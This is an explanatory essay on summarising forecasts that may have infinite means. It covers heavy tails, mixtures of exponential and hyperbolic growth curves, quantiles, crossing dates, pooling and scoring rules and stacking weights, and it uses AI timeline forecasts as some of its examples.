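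The infinity comes only from extremely low levels of consumption, which supports these critics. With 30 closely grouped observations, k = 1 and η = 2, the contributions to the average start to rise only when consumption falls below about a five-millionth of its expected level. People would have starved long before that. Weitzman himself later called the infinite price "an absurd result" in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2013). He kept the theorem as a "cautionary tale", warning that an analyst who ignores the tail may leave out most of what matters, even if the true answer is finite.

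### Tail indices in climate models

Whether larger and more realistic models have the same problem can partly be tested. In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2021) ran three widely used climate-economy models, DICE, FUND and PAGE, 100,000 times each with randomly drawn parameters. They then estimated the tail index of the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting a little more carbon dioxide, expressed in today's money. An index below 1 would mean the average cost does not exist.

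The table gives their maximum-likelihood estimates for a risk aversion of 1 and three rates at which people discount the future simply because it is later.

| Model | 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 6.6 | 9.0 | 17.1 |
| PAGE | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| FUND | 0.54 | 0.62 | 3.5 |

DICE and PAGE have finite means and variances at every rate. FUND has an infinite mean at the two lower rates. At 3% its mean is finite, but two other estimators give a tail index of about 1.4, which would make its variance infinite.

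Anthoff and Tol trace the gap between DICE and FUND to how the models apply damage. DICE removes a fraction of consumption, whereas FUND subtracts an amount, which can bring consumption close to zero. PAGE also subtracts an amount, but it draws its parameters from triangular distributions, which have fixed lower and upper limits. PAGE's thin tail is therefore partly a result of its builders' choice of distributions. A test on simulated draws also measures only the part of the tail that the draws reach, and k-hat has the same limitation.

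They also examined 2,786 published estimates from 148 papers. The index ranged from about 1.0 to 1.3, depending on the weighting and estimator, but was never significantly above 1, so they could not rule out an infinite mean. The published version, *Testing the Dismal Theorem* (2022), describes this as "qualified support" for the theorem.

### The fastest curve takes over

If the forecaster knows every growth rate exactly, or can set a firm upper limit on them, a mixture of exponential curves has a finite mean on every date. The fastest curve still comes to dominate it. Suppose one curve grows by 2% a year and has a weight of 99%, and the other grows by 10% and has a weight of 1%. They contribute equally to the mean when

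0.01 × e^(0.10t) = 0.99 × e^(0.02t)

which gives t = log(99)/0.08, or about 57 years. At that point the slow curve has reached 3.2, the fast one 312 and the mean 6.2. After 100 years the fast curve supplies 97% of the mean, although the forecaster still gives it a 1% chance of being right.

Weitzman's *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998) applies the same mathematics to quantities that shrink. At a discount rate r, a dollar received in t years is worth e^(−rt) today. When r is uncertain, Weitzman argued for averaging these discount factors, not the rates. The factor with the lowest rate shrinks most slowly, so in the long run it makes up nearly the whole average. With even odds on 1% and 7%, the average factor after 100 years is 0.18, which corresponds to a constant rate of 1.7%, compared with 4% from averaging the rates. Freeman, Groom and Pizer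 trace declining discount rates to this work and note that the UK and France have adopted them. Weitzman rules out negative rates, so no discount factor can exceed 1 and the average can't become infinite.

A few extreme paths can account for most of a mean even when the distribution is known and its mean is finite. Martin (2012), in *On the Valuation of Long-Dated Assets*, simulated 400 paths of an investment's return, adjusted for time and risk, in a lognormal model. The true mean is 1 on every date. After 250 years, only two of the 400 paths were above 1, and the true median was less than one in a million. One path had exceeded 2,700 at some point.

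A hyperbolic curve comes to dominate the mean differently from an exponential one. The next table gives the date when the faster curve accounts for half of the mean, first for the 10% and 2% exponentials and then for the two curves of the running example.

| Weight on the faster curve | Fast exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | year 57 | year 9.38 |
| 0.1% | year 86 | year 9.76 |
| one in a million | year 173 | year 9.985 |

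Each tenfold cut in the fast exponential's weight delays the date when it dominates the mean by about 29 years, so a small enough weight moves that date beyond any the forecaster cares about. The fast exponential also never supplies quite all of the mean, whereas the hyperbolic curve supplies all of it by year 10, whatever its weight.

Exponential curves produce an infinite mean only when uncertainty about the growth rate is heavy-tailed, and a firm upper limit on that rate keeps the mean finite at all times. A hyperbolic curve can produce an infinite mean even when every parameter is known exactly, and a limit on its growth coefficient only sets the earliest date on which the curve can reach infinity. Taking logarithms helps with uncertain exponentials, because log(y) is gt, which has a finite mean whenever g does, but it doesn't help once a hyperbolic curve may have reached infinity.

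## What can be reported instead of a mean?

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, advise forecasters to look at quantities other than the mean when a distribution has a heavy tail. In practice, they would abandon the mean for any tail index up to 2.5. The estimates for world product (0.55) and population (1.22) are both below that threshold.

Quantiles are the obvious replacement, because the 95% quantile is the same whether the outcomes above it are large or infinite. A forecaster can also report when the quantity will pass a threshold instead of how large it will be on a given date.

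### The quantile rule

*Quantile of a Mixture* (Bernard and Vanduffel, 2014) defines the q-quantile as the smallest number x such that y is at most x with probability at least q. If no number qualifies, the quantile is infinite by convention.

On date t, the mixture puts probability w·F(t) on infinity and 1 − w·F(t) on finite values. As x increases, the probability that y is at most x rises towards 1 − w·F(t) but can't exceed it. The q-quantile is therefore finite if q is less than 1 − w·F(t), and infinite if q is greater, because no finite x is then large enough for the probability to reach q. If the two are equal, the quantile is finite only if the probability reaches its limit at some finite x. It doesn't when some hyperbolic paths are just about to blow up, because their values have no upper bound.

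For the median, q is 0.5. F(t) never exceeds 1, so a weight below one half can't make the median infinite on any date. With a weight of 60% and a blow-up date spread evenly between year 8 and year 18, the median becomes infinite at year 16.3.

With a weight of 10%, the probability of a blow-up reaches 1% at year 9 and 5% at year 13. The 99% and 95% quantiles become infinite on those dates:

| Year | Median | 95% quantile | 99% quantile |
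|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 243 |
| 8.9 | 9.3 | 17.9 | 77,000 |
| 9 | 9.5 | 19.0 | infinite |
| 12 | 20.1 | 609 | infinite |
| 12.9 | 25.2 | 193,000 | infinite |
| 13 | 25.8 | infinite | infinite |

These numbers follow from Bernard and Vanduffel's formula, which splits q between the candidates so that both reach their share at the same value. In year 12, the 95% consists of all of the exponential curve's 90% and half of the hyperbolic curve's 10%. The mixture's 95% quantile is therefore the hyperbolic curve's median, which follows the path that blows up in year 13. The 99% includes nine tenths of the hyperbolic curve's 10%, so the 99% quantile follows the path that blows up in year 9.

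Quantiles also avoid some of the earlier difficulties with means. The quantile of log(y) is the logarithm of the quantile of y, so the choice of scale doesn't matter. Forecasters also don't have to agree on where the hyperbolic curve will fail, because the 95% quantile in year 12 is 609 whether the paths above it go to infinity or level off at a million.

Simulations work too, as long as the program ranks infinite draws above all finite ones. In 10,000 draws for year 10, the share of infinite draws will typically be within about 0.14 percentage points of the true 2%.

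A finite median can still be a poor summary. If the exponential curve has an uncertain growth rate and every hyperbolic path is above it, the mixture's median is the 0.5/(1 − w) quantile of the exponential forecast, where w is the hyperbolic curve's weight. That is the 56th percentile for a weight of 10%, the 83rd for 40% and the 98th for 49%. The median therefore changes little when the weight is small, but moves far into the exponential forecast's upper tail as the weight approaches one half.

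### Drawing it on a fan chart

A fan chart plots several quantiles against time and shades the bands between them. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) describes the Bank of England's fan charts for inflation, which show prediction intervals at increasing horizons. Roodman charts simulated paths of world product by percentile.

Mixtures generally have no closed formula for their quantiles. *Mixing it up* (2024), a study of inflation risk, finds the q-quantile by searching numerically for the value at which the cumulative probability equals q. Because all the quantiles come from a single distribution, their lines can't cross, as they can when each quantile is fitted separately.

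With a hyperbolic curve in the mixture, the search sometimes has no solution. The program should first compare q with 1 − w·F(t) and search only if q is smaller. Without this check, the search may run forever or return the largest number it tried.

The line for each quantile q should run off the top of the chart as it approaches the date when w·F(t) reaches 1 − q, with that date printed beside it. Many plotting programs silently omit infinite points, and if a line stops without a label, a reader could think data are missing. In the example, lines below 90% stay finite. From year 9 to year 13, the band between 95% and 99% has a lower edge but no upper one.

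The vertical axis should be logarithmic, though no axis can show infinity. A narrow strip under the chart can show w·F(t), which here rises from zero at year 8 to 10% at year 18.

### Crossing dates

The forecast can also be turned round, by asking when the curve first passes some threshold M. In the running example, the exponential curve crosses M at log(M)/0.25. For a hyperbolic curve with blow-up date T, setting (1 − t/T)^(−2.5) equal to M and solving for t gives

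crossing date = T × (1 − M^(−0.4))

This is always earlier than T. With a blow-up date of year 10, the crossing dates are:

| Threshold | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | year 9.2 | year 6.0 |
| 100 | year 18.4 | year 8.4 |
| 1,000 | year 27.6 | year 9.4 |
| 1 million | year 55.3 | year 9.96 |
| 1 billion | year 82.9 | year 9.997 |

The mean crossing date is finite. A hyperbolic path that added an enormous value to the mean of y adds only a small number to this mean, and with a weight of one in a million it has almost no effect.

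The hyperbolic curve's crossing dates barely depend on the threshold once it is high. Raising the threshold from a million to a billion delays the crossing by two weeks, compared with almost 28 years for the exponential curve. This helps when people disagree about the right threshold, but it also means that the date for a very high threshold is practically the blow-up date and relies on the formula at levels where few people trust it. A forecaster should pick a threshold that matters in its own right and that the curve could plausibly reach before the formula stops holding.

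### When the answer may be "never"

A curve with a ceiling creates the opposite problem. If a logistic curve levels off at 500, it never reaches 1,000, so its crossing date is infinite. Any positive weight on such a curve makes the mean crossing date infinite.

Exponential curves can also give an infinite mean date. The normally distributed growth rate used earlier (a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points) does so because it has a one in 3.5 million chance of being zero or negative, in which case the quantity never reaches any threshold above its starting value.

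The usual alternatives are the median date, the mean date given that the crossing happens, and the probability of crossing by a stated year. They can give very different impressions. Suppose the threshold is 1,000, the hyperbolic curve has a weight of 10%, and its blow-up date is again uncertain. The table compares two forecasters. The first gives the exponential curve 80% and the curve with a ceiling 10%, while the second gives them 30% and 60%.

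| Summary | Ceiling has a weight of 10% | Ceiling has a weight of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Median date | year 27.6 | never |
| Mean date, given a crossing | year 25.9 | year 23.8 |
| Probability by year 20 | 10% | 10% |
| Probability by year 30 | 90% | 40% |

The second forecaster thinks a crossing is much less likely but reports an earlier mean date, because moving weight from the exponential curve to the ceiling removes late crossings from the average and leaves the early ones in. A mean date like this is misleading unless it appears with the probability of any crossing.

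Medical statisticians have the same difficulty with patients who may never relapse. *Analysis of Survival Curves* notes that medians can't account for the final part of a survival curve, and suggests supplementing them with measures such as milestones, the share of patients who survive to a given time.

Another option is the restricted mean, which counts every event after a chosen limit as happening at that limit. *Statistical Issues and Lessons Learned From COVID-19 Clinical Trials* explains that it equals the area under the survival curve up to the limit. With a limit of year 50, the two forecasters' restricted means are year 28.3 and year 39.5, which at least puts them in the right order. With a limit of year 100, they are year 33.3 and year 69.5, so a restricted mean means little unless its limit is reported with it.

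The probability of "never" is also very hard to estimate. In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) simulated 5,000 patients, all of whom would eventually have the event. When they stopped following patients between times 2 and 3, the curves appeared to have levelled off, and the standard tests also indicated this. The fitted model estimated that about 55% of patients would never have the event. When they followed the same patients until between times 6 and 7, the tests again indicated that the curves had levelled off, but the estimate fell to 25%.

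Putter and Andersen therefore recommend modelling the probability that the event has happened by each date, along with the probability that something else has ruled it out. They applied this to 1,406 leukaemia patients after bone marrow transplants, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. In a model with a "cured" group, patients over 30 appeared slightly more likely to be cured, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. When Putter and Andersen counted deaths separately, they found that more of the older patients had died before they could relapse.

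For growth forecasts, the equivalent of such a death might be a war or a ban that stops the growth. A forecaster can either include these possibilities or state that the forecast assumes they won't happen. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach, giving a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. An estimate of the overall probability would also have to account for a possible slowdown.

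### Where the median date falls

The median date always exists if "never" counts as the latest possible date, and forecasters often quote it alone. But when the candidate curves give very different dates, the median can fall on a date that is unlikely under all of them.

Suppose a fast curve has a weight of 42.5%, an exponential curve 47.5% and a slower curve 10%. (These are close to the weights in the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress.) The fast curve crosses the threshold within three years, almost all of the exponential curve's probability comes later, and the slow curve doesn't cross before year 20. To reach 50%, the median needs all of the fast curve's 42.5% and another 7.5 points from the exponential curve:

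(50 − 42.5)/47.5 = 15.8%

The overall median is therefore about the 16th percentile of the exponential curve's forecast. If the exponential curve's crossing date has a median of year 10, and the logarithm of that date has a standard deviation of 0.3, the overall median is year 7.4. That is early for the exponential curve and impossibly late for the fast curve, though a reader might take it for the forecaster's best guess.

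Greater uncertainty about the exponential curve makes the overall median earlier. If the standard deviation doubles to 0.6, the exponential curve's own median stays at year 10, but its 16th percentile gets earlier and the overall median becomes year 5.5. Late crossings also become more likely, so the probability of crossing by year 15 falls from 86% to 78%. A reader who sees only the median would conclude that the forecaster expects everything to happen sooner.

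The overall median falls below the exponential curve's 50th percentile whenever the fast curve has more weight than the slow one. Widening a lognormal forecast then makes the overall median earlier. If the slow curve has more weight, widening makes the median later, and if the two weights are equal, it has no effect.

The median is also sensitive to the weights when the fast curve has nearly half of the total. With the standard deviation back at 0.3, moving 6.5 points of weight from the exponential curve to the fast one brings the fast curve to 49% and moves the median from year 7.4 to year 5.5. Moving another two points brings the median inside the first three years. Over the full 8.5-point shift, the probability of crossing by year 3 rises only from about 43% to 51%, which better describes how much the forecaster's opinion has changed.

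Reporting another single date instead of the mean is no safer, because the same forecast can give several different dates. In the original version of this example, the most likely year is one of the first three, the median is year 7.4, and running only the most heavily weighted curve with its median parameters gives year 10.

Readers have confused these statistics. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, AI Futures Project complains that newspapers compared its earlier most likely year with later medians, or with the output of a model run at its median parameters. The difference between two such figures reflects the change of statistic as well as any change of opinion.

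Even a real change in the median can be hard to interpret. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that corrections moved the median of one version from August 2027 to November 2029. It calls the change substantial but says significant probability would still have remained on the earlier date. Probabilities by the end of each year would have shown readers both the shift and the probability that remained.

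### A report in two parts

A forecaster predicting the quantity itself, y, can treat the infinity separately. For each of a series of dates t, the forecaster gives w·F(t), the probability that the curve has blown up by then, and the distribution of y assuming it has not. The forecaster also shows each candidate curve's own forecast beside the combined one.

The forecaster gets the quantiles for the second part by discarding the infinite outcomes and dividing the remaining probabilities by 1 − w·F(t). In year 10 of the running example, with a 10% weight on the hyperbolic curve, the probability of a blow-up is 2%. After the division, the exponential curve has a probability of 0.90/0.98, or about 92%, and the hyperbolic paths that are still finite have the other 8%.

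| Year | Probability of blow-up | Median if none | 95% quantile if none | 99% quantile if none | Median of the hyperbolic curve alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1% | 9.5 | 13.3 | 323 | 19 |
| 10 | 2% | 12.2 | 16.1 | 420 | 39 |
| 13 | 5% | 25.8 | 27.0 | 826 | infinite |
| 16 | 8% | 54.6 | 54.6 | 1,450 | infinite |

The exponential curve alone gives the same figures as the column of medians, because in this example it has no uncertainty of its own.

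The second part should report quantiles instead of a mean, because even the paths that are still finite have an infinite mean as long as new blow-ups remain possible.

A reader also has to look at both parts together. The 95% quantile is 40% above the median in year 9, 5% above it in year 13 and equal to it in year 16. This gap narrows only because the fastest paths have moved into the column for blow-ups, but it makes the forecast seem more certain. From year 18 on, the second part contains only the exponential curve, while the first part shows a 10% chance of a blow-up.

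w and F(t) are worth publishing separately as well as their product. A reader who would give the hyperbolic curve 2% instead of 10% can then multiply by F(10) = 20% to get a 0.4% probability of a blow-up by year 10. If only the product appears, the reader can't tell whether a low figure reflects doubts about the curve or a late blow-up date.

Some institutions already put less emphasis on a single combined forecast. In a 2024 review of the Bank of England's forecasting, former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke recommended that the Bank retire its fan chart and use scenarios more (Aikman and Barwell, 2026). In 2026 the Bank chose not to publish a central forecast. In *Central reservations*, a speech about that decision, Taylor recalls only one recent precedent, in May 2020, when the Bank replaced its central projection and fan chart with one illustrative scenario for the pandemic.

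Separate scenarios show clearly what each assumption implies, but they can miss an important risk. Brignone, Goel and colleagues (2026) report in *Making scenarios add up* that Bank staff now use statistical tools to check whether their scenarios capture the main risks to the economy. Scenarios without probabilities also leave readers to supply their own weights. A reader who sees an exponential and a hyperbolic forecast side by side may assume the forecaster thinks them equally likely, so the weights should appear on the same page.

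Lifland and colleagues likewise list each method's result alongside their overall judgement. For the arrival of AI that could replace a company's human researchers, a simple extrapolation of AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, depending on how uncertainty about the inputs is handled. Extrapolating how much staff say AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. Readers who distrust the staff surveys can ignore the mid-2028 result.

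### Showing the mean as a warning

The infinite mean may still be worth printing. In year 10 of the example, readers can't tell from a median of 12.2 that the forecast includes a hyperbolic curve. Printing the infinite mean beside it would show them that the extreme outcomes outweigh everything else, and that the most useful next step may be to find out whether those outcomes can really happen.

Taleb and colleagues also object to relying on probabilities alone. The probability of exceeding a threshold can be forecast even when the mean can't, but they consider it nearly useless for managing risk. The loss, unlike the probability, has no upper limit, so a small error in the probability can correspond to a huge error in the expected loss. They point out that insurers hedge with the expected shortfall, which is the average loss beyond a chosen quantile.

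For a mixture with a hyperbolic curve, the expected shortfall is infinite whenever the mean is, so neither figure can be used to tell a serious risk from a negligible one. In the earlier lognormal example, the mean was infinite from the first day, when a blow-up was almost impossible. Reporting the probability of a blow-up draws attention to the tail just as well, and also shows how likely the danger is and when it arises.

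Taleb and colleagues are right that a probability doesn't indicate how much is at stake. The infinite mean doesn't either, since hardly anyone expects the quantity to become infinite. To show what is at stake, the forecaster has to describe what would happen on the paths where the formula gives infinity.

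## Does another rule for combining the curves avoid the infinity?

A mixture averages the probabilities that the candidate curves give to each value. Forecasters can instead average the curves' quantiles, multiply their densities or take the median across the curves. For three weights on the hyperbolic curve, the table shows how much probability each rule puts on infinity in year 13 of the running example, when F(t) is 50%.

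| Rule | Weight of one in a million | Weight of 10% | Weight of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | one in 2 million | 5% | 30% |
| Averaging quantiles | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Multiplying densities | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted median across curves | 0 | 0 | 50% |

### Averaging quantiles

Quantile averaging takes the same quantile from each curve and averages the values:

combined q-quantile = w × (hyperbolic q-quantile) + (1 − w) × (exponential q-quantile)

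With ordinary forecasts, quantile averaging gives a narrower result than a mixture. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) combines two bell curves centred on 1 and 3. Their mixture has two humps, while their quantile average has one hump and generally thinner tails than either original curve. A forecaster worried about extreme values might therefore expect quantile averaging to help.

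Averaging the curves' quantiles makes the problem worse when one curve is hyperbolic. Half of the hyperbolic paths have blown up by year 13, so that curve's quantiles are infinite from the median upwards. Any positive weight on them, however small, makes the averaged quantiles infinite too. The combined forecast therefore gives infinity a probability of F(t), the same as if the hyperbolic curve had all the weight. With a 10% weight on the hyperbolic curve, even the 45% quantile, which is still finite, is about 400, compared with 25.8 for the mixture.

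Averaging quantiles would not make the mean finite. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that it gives the same mean as averaging probabilities. A distribution's mean is the average of its quantiles over all levels from 0 to 1, and the result is the same whether the forecaster averages over levels or over curves first.

*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) explains that the two rules rest on different views of why forecasts disagree. Quantile averaging treats the forecasts as noisy estimates of one true distribution, so the differences between them should cancel out. A mixture treats them as alternative futures and keeps the differences. The mixture's assumption fits exponential and hyperbolic curves better, because they represent incompatible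 theories of how growth works.

### Multiplying densities

The logarithmic pool raises each curve's density to the power of its weight, multiplies the results and rescales them to add up to 1:

combined density is proportional to (hyperbolic density)^w × (exponential density)^(1−w)

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2016) discusses geometric pooling, which combines the curves' probabilities by multiplying them. The exponential curve gives infinity a probability of zero, so the combined probability of infinity is also zero. The same happens to any outcome that a curve with a positive weight gives zero probability, however likely the other curves make it.

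The rule also thins the tail among finite values. If two densities have power-law tails, the tail index of their logarithmic pool is the weighted average of their indices. For example, if a density with index 0.4 gets 10% of the weight and one with index 2 gets 90%, the pool has an index of 1.84 and therefore a finite mean.

The logarithmic pool also rules out any value to which the hyperbolic curve gives no probability. To show this, we need some spread in the exponential forecast, so suppose again that its growth rate is normally distributed with a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. In year 13, even the slowest hyperbolic path, which reaches infinity in year 18, is already at 24.6. The hyperbolic curve therefore gives no probability to lower values, but the exponential forecast puts 47% of its probability there. The pool excludes all of those values, even though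 the hyperbolic curve has a weight of only 10%. Removing the infinity this way raises the median to about 39, compared with 28 for the mixture and 25.8 for the exponential curve alone.

From year 18 on, the pool doesn't exist because every hyperbolic path is infinite and every exponential path is finite. No outcome is possible under both curves, so there is nothing to rescale. A blow-up date with no firm upper limit would avoid both problems, but the mean would again be infinite if the exponential forecast gave infinity even a one in a million chance for some other reason. In year 13, the pool would then give infinity a chance of about 7.5 in a million.

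On yes-or-no questions, the logarithmic pool amounts to averaging log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The hyperbolic curve gives a 50% chance of a blow-up by year 13, a log-odds of zero. The exponential curve gives a 0% chance, a log-odds of minus infinity, so the average is also minus infinity and the combined probability is zero. Even for ordinary probabilities, the method has no clear advantage. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports five runs of an AI forecasting system on each question, and averaging their log-odds did not consistently beat averaging their probabilities.

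A veto makes sense if a source has good grounds for ruling something out. The exponential curve rules out infinity only because of its formula, and the forecaster is unsure whether that formula is right.

### Taking the median across curves

Another option is to take, at each x, the median of the curves' probabilities that y is at most x. Taking the median quantile at each probability level gives the same answer under certain conditions, according to *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*.

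With equal weights, the median can differ from the average only if there are at least three curves. Suppose the third is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 500. In year 13 it predicts 24.7 and the exponential curve predicts 25.8, while almost every hyperbolic path is higher. The median is therefore 25.8 at nearly every quantile. It would still be 25.8 if the hyperbolic curve predicted 30 instead of a likely blow-up, because the median depends only on that curve being the highest, not on how high it is.

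The median forecast can change abruptly with the list of candidates. If the forecaster replaces the logistic curve with a second, nearly identical hyperbolic one, hyperbolic curves become the majority and the probability of infinity jumps from 0 to 50%. In an equally weighted mixture, it would rise from 17% to 33%. A weighted median still jumps, but does so when w passes one half.

Howerton and colleagues describe the median as the most extreme form of trimming, which discards outlying forecasts. Trimming makes sense when an outlier comes from a data error, but less sense when the outlier is the reason for making the forecast.

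Some rules adjust the mixture instead of replacing it. Statisticians have proved that a mixture of well-calibrated but different forecasts is too spread out, and one remedy passes the mixture's cumulative probabilities through an adjustable curve called a beta distribution. With both of the curve's parameters set to 2, a 5% probability of infinity shrinks to 0.7%, but the mean is still infinite. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares this remedy with several other rules.

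### The choice of scale

A forecaster who averages quantiles must choose whether to average the quantity, its logarithm, its reciprocal or the date on which it crosses a threshold. To use dates, the forecaster averages the dates on which the curves reach each value, then reads off the value reached by year 13. The table uses a weight of 10% and an exponential curve without spread.

| Year 13 | 40% quantile | 75% quantile | 99% quantile |
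|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging quantiles of y | 97 | infinite | infinite |
| Averaging quantiles of log(y) | 36 | infinite | infinite |
| Averaging quantiles of 1/y | 28.5 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| Averaging crossing dates | 27.8 | 29.8 | 31.3 |
| Mixture, on any scale | 25.8 | 25.8 | infinite |

With the same curves and weights, the 75% quantile is infinite on two scales and below 30 on the other two. Taking reciprocals turns an infinite value into zero, so the combined forecast never exceeds 28.7 and doesn't show the possible blow-up.

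The mixture is unaffected by the choice of scale because it averages probabilities, and the chance that y has reached 100 by year 13 equals the chance that its crossing date is year 13 or earlier. The logarithmic pool is also unaffected, since changing the scale multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point.

The choice of scale is easy to overlook when forecasts are close together. In *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026) combined three forecasts of flu hospitalisations in Massachusetts using both the ordinary mean of the quantiles and the geometric mean, which is an average on the logarithmic scale. The results were similar.

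### How the rules perform on ordinary forecasts

None of the published comparisons below involves a forecast with any probability on infinity. They do show when it pays to preserve disagreement.

Lichtendahl and colleagues tested the two averages on forecasts of US output growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Quantile averaging did better, whether the averaged probabilities were overconfident or underconfident. In a 2017 study by Busetti, cited in *Forecast combinations*, quantile averaging also beat the mixture and the logarithmic pool when the individual forecasts had large biases.

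Evidence from expert panels is less favourable to averaging quantiles. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) examined 49 studies in which experts had estimated uncertain quantities. Quantile averages gave the narrowest forecasts but were less accurate. In 28 of the studies, a standard test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the averages' stated probabilities were accurate.

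To find the reason, Howerton and colleagues simulated an epidemic among 1,000 people. They used four models with different rates of spread, and in one version the models also differed on whether immunity wears off. For each of ten possible versions of the true epidemic, they generated 1,000 outcomes and scored the combined forecasts against them. When the models differed on immunity, the mixture forecast total cases better than the quantile average for 84% of the outcomes. Some models predicted 500 to 1,000 cases and others included 1,500 to 2,000 as a possibility, but the quantile average had one of its two peaks between 1,000 and 1,500.

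Quantile averaging did better in 54% of cases for the height of the epidemic's peak, which barely depends on immunity. That share rose to 71% when the true rate of spread was the average of the models' rates, so that their differences really were like sampling error.

Shandross and colleagues studied flu forecasts, which give a larger test on real data. The forecasts came from 42 models and covered 54 US locations and 53 weeks over two seasons. The score is the weighted interval score, which penalises both wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them.

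| Rule | Improvement in score over a simple baseline | Outcomes inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 27% | 96% |
| Median of quantiles | 20% | 81% |
| Mean of quantiles | 16% | 78% |

The mixture's advantage came largely from the second season, which had an unusually early and large peak. In calmer periods the two quantile rules did better, and the mixture's 50% intervals were too wide, containing 57% of outcomes.

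An exponential and a hyperbolic curve represent different mechanisms, and the truth is unlikely to be a blend of the two. This resembles the case where Howerton's models differed on immunity.

### Scoring a forecast that includes infinity

With enough past forecasts, the choice of rule or weight can be left to a score. A common choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

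CRPS = ∫ (P(x) − step(x))² dx, taken over all x

Here P(x) is the forecast probability that y is at most x, and step(x) is 0 below the actual outcome and 1 from there on. If the forecast puts a positive probability p on infinity, P(x) never rises above 1 − p. The squared gap between P(x) and step(x) is then at least p² at every x beyond the outcome, so its integral over that endless range is infinite.

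In year 13, a hyperbolic weight of 10% gives p = 5%, so each unit of x adds at least 0.0025 to the integral. If the outcome is 25.8, the integral up to x = 1,000 is at least 2.4, and up to x = 1,000,000 it is at least 2,500. With a smaller weight, the integral grows more slowly but does not stop growing.

The CRPS can be infinite even when the forecast puts no probability on infinity. With a tail index of B, the gap falls like x^(−B) and its square like x^(−2B), which has a finite integral only if B is above 0.5. The running example's index is 0.4, so its CRPS is infinite. The estimate for world product, 0.55, is just high enough to give a finite CRPS, although the forecast's mean is infinite. Many programs would still fail to compute it, because they calculate the CRPS as the average distance between forecast and outcome minus half the average distance between two random draws from the forecast.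 Both averages are infinite here, so the difference is undefined.

The logarithmic score doesn't have this problem. It is the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so higher is better. Moving 5% of the probability to infinity multiplies the density at every finite value by 0.95, which lowers the score by 0.05 points. Each forecast must have a density, so the exponential curve needs some spread. The score also shows the weakness of the logarithmic pool. If the outcome in year 13 were 20, which is quite likely under the exponential curve, the pool would score minus infinity because it gave that outcome a density of zero.

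Quantile scores work as long as the quantiles are finite. If the forecast's q-quantile is Q, the penalty is (1 − q) × (Q − y) when the outcome y is below Q, and q × (y − Q) when it is above. The flu forecasters had to submit 23 quantiles, the highest at 99%. With a 10% weight on the hyperbolic curve, the 99% quantile is infinite from year 9 on, which would make the whole score infinite.

Stopping at a lower quantile avoids the infinity, but the score then ignores everything above that quantile. Shandross and colleagues built two mixtures that differed only in how they extended each model's tails beyond the submitted quantiles. The mixtures' average scores were 34.393 and 34.394.

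The CRPS can also count only part of the range. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) shows that weighting thresholds differently is equivalent to scoring the forecast on a transformed scale. The score is finite if that scale has an upper limit, but the forecaster has to choose the limit, much as with a cap.

Scoring forecasts of the date when the quantity crosses a chosen threshold avoids that choice, but the scoring period needs a last date. Cunen and colleagues forecast the first hard freeze of autumn in and around Norway, using about 50 runs of one weather model and 11 of another. Some runs ended before any freeze, and they took these to show only that the freeze would come later. For each date, they squared the difference between the forecast probability that the freeze had happened by then and the outcome, counted as 1 if it had and 0 if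 it had not. They added these squares to get the score. Each square is at most 1, so the score over a limited period is always finite. The same method would work for growth, with crossing the threshold in place of the first freeze.

### Weights chosen by past scores

Choosing weights to give the combined forecast the best possible score is called stacking. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, fit each model with one observation left out, record the density it gives to that observation, and repeat this for all n observations. They then choose the weights that maximise

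(1/n) × Σ log(w × hyperbolic density + (1 − w) × exponential density)

The method, written here for two curves, works with any proper score, meaning one on which forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Yao and colleagues prefer the logarithmic score.

The best weight depends heavily on the score. Wadsworth and Niemi (2025) note in *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* that forecasters commonly use the logarithmic score or the CRPS. With the CRPS, one past forecast with F(t) above zero makes the total infinite for every positive w. The best weight is then zero, even if the hyperbolic curve predicted every outcome better. When F(t) is tiny, a program that estimates the CRPS from simulated draws will usually miss the infinity and return an ordinary-looking weight, but the next run could return zero.

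Stacking with the logarithmic score gives a usable weight, but that weight isn't the probability that the curve is right. Suppose the exponential curve gave twice the hyperbolic curve's density to 6 of 10 outcomes, and half its density to the other 4. The stacking weight on the hyperbolic curve is 20%. Bayesian model averaging, which multiplies the densities to find each curve's probability, also gives 20% if the curves start out equally likely. With 60 outcomes against 40, the stacking weight is still 20%, but the hyperbolic curve's Bayesian probability falls to about one in a million.

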